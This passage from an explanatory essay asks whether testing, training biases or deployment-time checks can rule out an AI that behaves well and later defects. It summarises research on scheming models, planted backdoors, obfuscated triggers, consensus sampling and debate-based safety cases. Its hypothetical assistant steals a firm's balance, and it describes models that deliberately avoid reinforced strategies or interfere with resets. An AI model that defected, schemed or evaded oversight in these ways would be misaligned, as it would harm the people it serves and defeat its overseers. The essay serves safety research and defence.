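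Neyman says many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary and have no shorter explanation than "we checked". Hilton answered that the principle covers only coincidences too unlikely for chance to produce even once among all the circuits considered, which narrows the claim but doesn't prove it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture would imply a version in which the 99% is as close to 100% as one likes, for circuits without the property. Its author is inclined to think the conjecture is false, but notes that a refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field. A proof may be no easier to find, because ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

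ARC cares about the conjecture because it hopes to find explanations of neural networks and use them to estimate the risk of rare failures. Wu and Hilton studied this problem in small models. ARC has not worked directly on the conjecture for some time. Its post *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs from its internals better than random sampling can.

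## Whether training favours systems that never switch

Nobody can yet give an invariant, or an explanation covering every input, for a large language model. A firm that has only a clean test record may therefore rely on the weaker assumption that late-switch systems are possible but training is very unlikely to produce one. The tests alone can't support this assumption.

How far a clean record supports "never" depends on what the firm believed beforehand. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, illustrates this with a rule of the mathematician Laplace, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible before the first run. After $n$ clean runs, the chance that the next $k$ will also be clean is then

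$$\frac{n+1}{n+k+1}.$$

With 10,000 clean runs, the firm could be only 50% confident that the next 10,000 would be clean, and its confidence that the assistant will never fail would be zero. If the firm had instead started by giving a 50% probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, the same runs would raise that probability to 99.99%. Neither calculation includes a system whose failure rate changes at step 5,000. To include such systems, the firm needs a starting probability for each $D_n$, and a common proposal is to give simpler systems higher probabilities.

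### What a switch costs in bits

One measure of a system's simplicity is the length of the shortest program for it. A program for $D_n$ consists of a program for the good policy $G$, some instructions for counting steps and doing the bad action, and the number $n$. An arbitrary $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends, so doubling $n$ adds about one bit. Without the end marker, 1,000 takes 10 bits, 5,000 takes 13, and 906,150,257, where Pólya's conjecture first fails, takes 30.

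Round numbers take far fewer bits to specify. Written out in binary, $10^{100}$ has 333 digits, but a programmer can type it in Python as `10**100`, which takes seven characters, or 56 bits. That is shorter than any eight-digit number typed in full. The assistant that relies on Pólya's conjecture doesn't store its threshold. A preference for short programs therefore counts against having a switch, but it doesn't systematically count against later switches more than earlier ones. No feasible test reaches step $10^{100}$, so a longer test still wouldn't eliminate a system that switches there.

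Hutter describes an ideal predictor, devised by Ray Solomonoff, that gives every computable rule a starting weight, halved for each extra bit needed to write the rule as a program. After $n$ ones in a row, the probability it gives to a zero coming next is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $n$. For most $n$ this is below $1/n$, but it jumps when a short program can output $n$. If the ones stand for sunrises, the predictor gives doomsday a higher probability on day $2^{20}$ than on a random day with a number of similar size. Hutter admits this looks odd, but points out that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000.

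It is hard to say how much a few dozen bits would matter in real training. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect the outcome. First, a simpler algorithm leaves more of the network's weights free for other work that earns reward. If each bit takes up one weight, 50 bits take up one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion weights, and the effect is negligible. Second, training could favour simple functions even when they earn no more reward. If that preference were as strong as in Solomonoff's predictor, 50 extra bits would make a system about $10^{15}$ times less likely.

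The number of bits a switch adds to a Python program is also a poor guide to how much complexity it adds to a neural network. A network trained on text already has some representation of dates, counting and theft, so a switch might require less to be added than in a program written from scratch. It might require more if the network's architecture makes exact counting awkward.

### Why training might leave no switch

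Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to how it affects performance on the training examples. If no example reaches the switch, training doesn't reward the network for anything it does afterwards. Planted triggers are different because their makers trained the model on examples of the bad behaviour. An ordinary network may well make mistakes past the lengths it was trained on, but it is unlikely to correctly complete a transfer to a thief by chance.

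Training might also gradually remove a switch that arose by chance. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step unless the training examples push it back up. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.003%, a weight that no example uses will lose about 95% of its size after 100,000 steps. But a late switch needn't have weights of its own. Tracking the length of a conversation is useful for many purposes, and a network that does so already has most of what it needs to count towards a switch. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived further training, so even if training does remove a switch, it can do so slowly.

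The most direct evidence of a bias towards simple functions comes from measuring how much of the space of possible weights produces a given behaviour. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) examine the region around a trained network's weights in which its outputs stay almost the same. They estimate the probability that weights drawn at random, as developers do before training begins, would fall in that region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

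Scherlis and Belrose tested what they call the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise well because simple functions fill more of the space of possible weights, and training finds solutions roughly in proportion to the volume they fill. They trained one image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, and a second "poisoned" version with an added reward for doing badly on a separate set of images, so that it fitted the training data but did poorly on new images. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller region than the ordinary one, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference appeared even when they measured the regions using only training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

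This is evidence that training is biased against networks that fail on ordinary new inputs, but $D_{1000}$ doesn't fail on those. The estimates are also far too coarse to detect a short addition to a program. One in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, and the simplest version of the estimator is usually wrong by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training samples networks exactly in proportion to volume, is probably false for real networks.

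*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) mentions another bias, which is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A treacherous turn, by contrast, is a large change in response to a subtle cue. The blurred length thresholds in trained models are consistent with this bias. But language models also learn to respond very differently when "not" is added to a sentence, so the bias doesn't prevent abrupt changes that training rewards. The cue for defection also may not be subtle, since a real opportunity to take over a company's accounts may look quite unlike anything in a test.

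### A goal instead of a switch

$D_n$ is a good policy with something added, and most of the reasons for thinking it improbable concern the addition. A system that reasons from a goal needs no stored trigger to defect, so it needs no bits to encode $n$. Training also won't remove the planning that would lead it to defect, because the system uses that planning at every step.

The claim that training never rewards what happens after the switch is also a weaker argument here. Suppose the assistant pays invoices correctly because it expects the firm to replace it if it doesn't. Training rewards the correct payment and strengthens whatever produced it, including the reasoning about being replaced. Once replacement is no longer a threat, that reasoning will lead the assistant to act differently. When Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained a model that had been given suitable traits, reinforcement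 learning widened the gap between its monitored and unmonitored behaviour in this way.

A system that defects later needs a goal that conflicts with the firm's. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith estimates how much simplicity could favour one goal over another. A capable model must understand concepts such as honesty whatever its goal is, so goals differ only in which concept the model pursues. If it has $2^{50}$ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. Replacing an average goal with the simplest one then saves at most about 50 weights, and reasoning about when to defect might use more weights than that.

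The reasoning also takes time. *Distillation of "How Likely is Deceptive Alignment"*, a summary of work by Evan Hubinger, describes deceptive models as simpler than honest ones but slower. A training method that penalised computation would favour honesty, but according to the summary, such a method probably couldn't produce competitive models.

### Counting schemers

How probable a late switch is therefore depends largely on whether ordinary training produces systems with such goals. Carlsmith calls a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later a schemer. He sets out the main argument for expecting schemers, known as the counting argument, roughly as follows:

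- A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If training rewards collecting gold coins, for example, it must want gold coins or something very close to them.
- A schemer can want almost anything in the long term, such as paperclips or staples, and will collect the coins as a means to it.
- More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward.
- Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

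Belrose and Pope reject the assumption, made in the first two steps, that a model has a general ability to achieve goals and a separate slot for the goal, so that one could change the goal from coins to staples and leave the rest unchanged. They argue that such a design is wasteful, because the model must keep information that is useless for its actual task, and that what we call a goal is only a pattern in behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that with more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever, but would not start plotting to abolish surgery.

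In the discussion of their essay, one commenter objected that people's goals are also patterns in something more basic, and people do scheme. Another asked whether models would fail to learn goal-directed reasoning if developers trained them on tasks that require it. These are good objections to dismissing scheming outright, but they don't show that a model could have any of a vast range of goals equally easily, and the counting argument depends on that claim.

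The step from "more" to "probably" has caused most of the argument. Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fail on all new data. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

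Almost all of the functions that fit the training data give wrong answers to almost every other addition problem. Yet the network learned to add, so training doesn't select from these functions at random.

Hubinger replied that one should count programs instead of functions. A long tape of random bits can be run as a program. If a rule needs only the first part of the tape, the remaining bits can be anything, so a rule that is 100 bits shorter than another appears on $2^{100}$ times as many tapes. Addition has a shorter program than a table of 992 answers followed by nonsense. Counting this way, we should expect the network to learn addition, and the comparison with overfitting no longer refutes the counting argument.

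Counting programs doesn't favour every kind of late switch. The program for $G$ is shorter than the one for any $D_n$, and $G$ appears on more tapes than all the $D_n$ together if the instructions for switching take more than a few bits. Counting can favour schemers only if a goal-directed program that would accept almost any goal is short enough. One commenter compared "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in memory, with the longer "the goal is helpfulness". This argument works if the program already plans well enough to behave perfectly in training whatever its goal is, but the instructions for that planning also have to fit on the tape.

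Belrose and Pope also doubted that we can learn anything about neural networks by reasoning about random programs. Hubinger answered that he had used such reasoning to expose an error in their mathematics, and that it was not why he expected deception. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), he had called the biases of machine learning poorly understood, and had considered separately the cases where the result of training does and does not depend heavily on the order in which a model learns things. If it does, counting finished systems is of little use in predicting which one will emerge.

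Carlsmith doesn't accept the last step of the argument as stated. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemers' goals for every other goal, and each training step can halve the number of candidates. Then 100 steps would be enough to overcome the imbalance, and training a large model may take a million. But something other than reward must favour the non-schemer, since both earn the same reward by assumption. The extra reasoning that scheming requires might count against the schemer. Carlsmith still gives scheming substantial weight because so many goals could lead to it and he knows of no strong reason why training would avoid it, though he calls this version of the argument "unprincipled and informal."

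Belrose and Pope think even this version relies on a hidden assumption that all outcomes are about equally likely, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate is too confident. They show that one way of counting gives absurd results, which removes a reason to expect schemers but isn't evidence that schemers are rare. Their evidence that schemers are rare is mainly the biases towards smooth and simple functions, and nobody has shown how strongly those biases disfavour a system that reasons from a goal.

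The later measurements by Scherlis and Belrose bring the two sides closer in one respect, because volume is also a kind of count, of weight settings instead of functions or programs. If the volume hypothesis is roughly right, the question is whether schemers or honest models fill more of weight space, and no one has measured that. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states that the general argument applies only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and it is still unclear whether there is such a reason for neural networks.

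### Looking for switches that nobody planted

Researchers could measure how much a switch reduces a real network's volume by training pairs of models that differ only in whether they contain a planted switch, varying the threshold, and comparing the volumes. If a switch reduced the volume by millions of bits, it would be much more plausible that training rarely produces one by accident. Scherlis and Belrose hope that their volume estimates will eventually help to detect backdoors and scheming, but at present the errors in those estimates could easily be larger than the difference between the paired models.

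To measure how often normal training produces late switches, researchers would have to train many models without planting a switch, test them well beyond the lengths, dates and opportunities their developers used, and look for sudden changes. Any coherent defection would need a further check, because Dubiński and colleagues found that bad examples in the training data can create triggers by accident. If none of 300 independently trained models switched, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the rate. Supporting Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% would require about 3,000 models with no switches.

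Testing many independently trained models could put a bound on how often training produces a system that switches, but only small models are cheap enough to train in such numbers, and they may not be able to reason about tests at all. Developers train few models of the largest size, and those share so much data and so many methods that they hardly count as independent. A single clear case of switching in a normally trained model would therefore be more informative than a few dozen models with clean records. The bound would also apply only to switches within the range the tests cover.

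## Checking each input during use

Nobody knows how often training produces late-switch systems, so a firm might check each input or action as it comes instead of trying to rule out such systems before release. This check needs no test horizon, because it examines step 5,000 when the assistant gets there. But the check has to work at the moment the trigger appears, and the firm has to keep running it for as long as it uses the assistant.

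### Flagging a trigger when it appears

A planted backdoor can be undetectable to someone who has only the model. A defender who also has the input that triggers it has more to go on. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study when this is enough. They describe a game about classifiers that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier $f$.
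2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored classifier $f^*$ that disagrees with $f$ at $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and an ordinary random input, or $f^*$ and $x^*$. She has to say which.

The defender can read the classifier's full description and see its answers on random inputs.

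The defender has a chance because the attacker must commit to $f$ before seeing the random trigger $x^*$. Suppose every classifier in the class answers 1 on one secret invoice number and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing $x^*$, he would make $x^*$ the secret number of $f$ and give $f^*$ a different one at random. The defender would then see a classifier with a random secret number and an unrelated invoice whether she was given $f$ or $f^*$, so she could only guess.

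Whether she can win depends on how varied the possible classifiers are. The usual measure is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs on which these classifiers can produce every combination of answers. Agarwal's threshold systems have $d = 1$ because they can give either answer to a single input, but none answers 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least

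$$1 - 15d\varepsilon,$$

and that her chance of winning can be made close to 1 only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Her method is to learn a new classifier from a small sample of the suspect one's answers and compare the two on the input in question. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, but large enough to learn from. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

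A rare trigger is hard to find before release, but its rarity helps the defender here because it limits how often $f^*$ can differ from $f$. If $d$ is a million and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. For standard neural networks, however, $d$ grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. If $d$ is a trillion, the theorem gives no guarantee even for a trigger as rare as a secret twelve-digit invoice number, which appears once in a trillion random invoices.

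The general method also takes exponential time. An efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for logical circuits of polynomial size. The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. He then alters the key so that the circuit gives the same answers everywhere except at $x^*$, hard-codes the opposite of the original answer at $x^*$, and obfuscates the result. Even given the circuit and $x^*$, the defender can't efficiently tell whether the answer at $x^*$ is the original one.

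### When nobody draws the trigger at random

Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy between backdoors and deceptively aligned models fails here, because a deceptive model's trigger comes from its architecture and training and isn't chosen at random. The learning-based defence is also less convincing for deceptive models, since a similar learning process is supposed to have produced the bad behaviour.

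They are more hopeful about defences that look at how a model reaches its answer, and they give one for decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and the last answer leads to a "leaf" that contains the verdict. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at least 99% of uniformly random inputs reach a leaf within 16 questions. Suppose $f^*$ differs from $f$ on at most one input in ten billion. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths as $x^*$, so very few inputs can follow both, and the paths must contain at least 34 questions between them. Since $f$ probably asks at most 16, $f^*$ probably asks at least 18. The defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and flag any that needs 17 questions or more.

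Nobody has a comparable sign for large neural networks. A defender who knows how developers trained a model may still do better than the theorem about circuits suggests, because the attacker in that proof keeps his original key secret, and anyone with the key could easily spot the trigger.

### Acting only when the likely models agree

A system can also protect against a late switch by considering several explanations of what it has learned and asking for help when they disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a human this way. It starts with a list of possible models of the human, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the human chooses an action.

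At each step, the learner ranks the models by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to that action, and asks the human with the remaining probability. Suppose it selects two models. One assigns probability 0.9 to a clerk paying an invoice and 0.1 to the clerk holding it, and the other assigns 0.7 and 0.3. The learner then pays with probability 0.7, holds with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2.

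Suppose the learner is imitating an honest clerk and has two models of her. $H$ is correct. $D_T$ agrees with $H$ until step $T$, when it predicts that the clerk will send the firm's balance to a stranger. Let $D_T$ start with 99% of the weight and $H$ with 1%, and let $\alpha$ be 0.001, so that the learner considers both models.

Before step $T$ the models make the same predictions, so if they give the clerk's choices a probability of one, the learner acts without asking. At step $T$, $H$ gives the theft a probability of zero and $D_T$ gives the correct payment a probability of zero. The lowest probability for every action is now zero, so the learner is certain to ask. The clerk pays the supplier. Because $D_T$ gave this payment a probability of zero, its weight falls to zero. The learner never carries out the theft, whether $T$ is 5,000 or $10^{100}$.

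With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner would have ignored $H$ and sent the money, so $\alpha$ has to be well below the prior weight $w$ of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model then stays among the serious models forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. As long as it does, the learner is never more likely to take an action on its own than the human would be to take it. So if the clerk would never pay a stranger, the learner won't do so at any step either.

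This guarantee covers all future time, but it assumes that one of the models describes the human exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of $w$, and they have no general method for making one.

### How often the learner has to ask

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the learner asks at step $t$, and let $|A|$ be the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected value of the sum of $\theta_t^3$ over all steps is at most

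$$\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

If every model is certain of the human's next action, $\theta_t$ is always 0 or 1, so the bound on the sum of $\theta_t^3$ also bounds the expected number of questions. Otherwise the learner may keep asking forever, though less and less often. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of $\theta_t^3$ would be finite, but the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop.

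The bound is extremely loose. In a toy example, the learner chose restaurants for three fussy clients and had about half a million models of the travel agent it was imitating. If the models all start with equal weight, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit.

Christiano objected that the learner could still have to ask an enormous number of questions if there are many treacherous models. Suppose there are $N$ treacherous models, each with enough weight for the learner to consider it, and each defects at a different step. The learner has to ask at least $N$ questions, because each one eliminates only one model. If the shortest honest model is 100 bits longer than the shortest treacherous one, there could be about $2^{100}$ treacherous models at least as simple as the honest one, since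 one can make variants of a short program by adding unused bits. At one question per second, eliminating them would take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ years. A 100-bit difference is only one part in ten billion for models a trillion bits long.

Cohen agreed that the worst case grows at least in proportion to $1/w$, but gave several reasons to expect better. Early on, a single answer from the human will rule out a large share of the wrong models. Later, many treacherous models may choose the same moments to defect, because they have much more to gain at some moments than at others, and one question then eliminates all of them. He also thought treacherous models would probably be longer than honest ones. A treacherous model has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that works out the human's action should itself be a shorter, honest model.

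Christiano answered that part of a program can be longer than the whole when written out separately, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He also doubted that competent treacherous models would choose the same moments to defect, since the human would almost certainly be asked at those moments and defecting at others would be safer. Cohen replied that no treacherous model gains by helping the others use up the human's patience.

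The argument about timing is hard to settle because it depends on the goals of hypothetical models. The disagreement about length matters more. As in the dispute over schemers, Cohen is probably right about models with an added switch, but perhaps not about models that reason from a goal. As long as $\alpha$ is low enough, though, this affects how many questions the human must answer, not whether the learner catches a defection.

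### Agreement between trained models

No existing system can keep a list of all plausible models of a person. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar idea to a few models that developers have already trained. Suppose there are $k$ models, and at least $s$ of them are safe, though nobody knows which. The method picks a model at random, generates a reply with it, and calculates the probability of that reply under each of the $k$ models. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. If it accepts nothing in $R$ attempts, it gives no reply.

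Suppose two of three payments assistants are honest and the third has a backdoor that may make it propose paying a stranger. If both honest assistants give that proposal a probability of zero, the method never accepts it. To get the payment accepted, an attacker would have to put the same backdoor into at least two of the three. In general, the probability that the method returns an unsafe reply is at most $R$ times the average probability of an unsafe reply among the safest $s$ models. If that average is one in a billion and $R$ is 100, the bound is one in ten million for that input, regardless of its date or length.

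The models must also agree often enough for the method to be useful. If the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities for each reply, summed over all possible replies, is 0.1, then 100 attempts will almost always produce a reply. If the sum is 0.001, 100 attempts will produce no reply about 90% of the time. Assistants that choose only between paying, holding and asking can easily agree, but two good models rarely write the same long report. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also argues that attackers who control the unsafe models can sharply weaken the protection. If all the models learned the same switch from similar training data, comparing them would not expose it.

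### Correcting errors as they occur

If each bad action does little enough harm, the firm can let some happen and train the assistant not to repeat them. In *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little. This requires that developers can collect new data and retrain the system before it does anything irreversible, and that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources.

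More precisely, let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost, provided an aligned system makes all later decisions. Let $k$ be the delay, in steps, before the system can learn from a decision. Over $T$ steps, the goal is to lose no more than an amount proportional to

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

compared with an aligned system. Suppose the payments assistant can lose at most £100 per invoice, and the firm retrains it after every 50. Then $\rho k$ is £5,000. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the bound is £500,000 for 10,000 invoices and £5 million for a million. The total grows, but the loss per invoice falls from £50 to £5.

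In his argument, Christiano replaces the aligned system's decisions, one at a time, with the assistant's. Each replacement adds at most $\rho$ to the total loss. Standard results about learning from a stream of examples then limit this total, even if the inputs change along the way. A switch at step 5,000 is one such change, and it produces errors until training corrects them. The standard results require a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so Christiano can only argue that they probably behave similarly.

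Even when stakes are low, the training signal still has to identify bad decisions for a system to be safe. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to supply that signal. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset. Developers use debates between AI systems to judge the agent's actions, and they keep retraining it on the results. They use the paper only if it passes a series of debates.

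Their argument has four main claims:

- Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- A system that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate below $\varepsilon$ during use.
- At that error rate, the agent can't take the $Z$ bad actions it would need to cause unacceptable harm.

If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and at most 1% are bad, it can take at most ten bad actions per run. That is acceptable if sabotage needs 100 bad actions, however cleverly the agent coordinates the ten. The resets are meant to stop it from spreading the sabotage over several runs, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets.

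They don't consider the argument strong with current techniques. One major gap is that a model might deliberately avoid some successful strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

### When one bad action is enough

An agent that takes 999,999 good actions and then one catastrophic one has an error rate of one in a million. That rate is within almost any limit, but if $Z = 1$, the agent has already done the harm. Buhl and colleagues say that their last claim then fails by definition. The claim about continued training also fails, because the agent made no errors for training to correct before it defected, and retraining it afterward can't undo irreversible damage.

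Christiano's bound also becomes useless if the assistant can transfer £10 million in one step, because $\rho$ is then £10 million and, from the first step, the bound is more than the firm owns. A spending cap enforced by ordinary code would lower $\rho$. A delay during which the bank can reverse a payment would also lower it, if someone notices the theft in time.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learners that can make irreparable mistakes. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so later good behaviour can't make up for one disaster. They prove that, in general, a learner that doesn't constantly ask a human mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, the learner can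 ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. As with Cohen and colleagues' learner, safety then depends on an assumption about the human and on the learner asking before it acts.

Buhl and colleagues suggest moving the correction to the same point. Developers would judge and train on candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, so a bad proposal would do no harm by itself. They expect this to help keep the error rate low but not to eliminate the problem, since the check could still approve the one action that matters.
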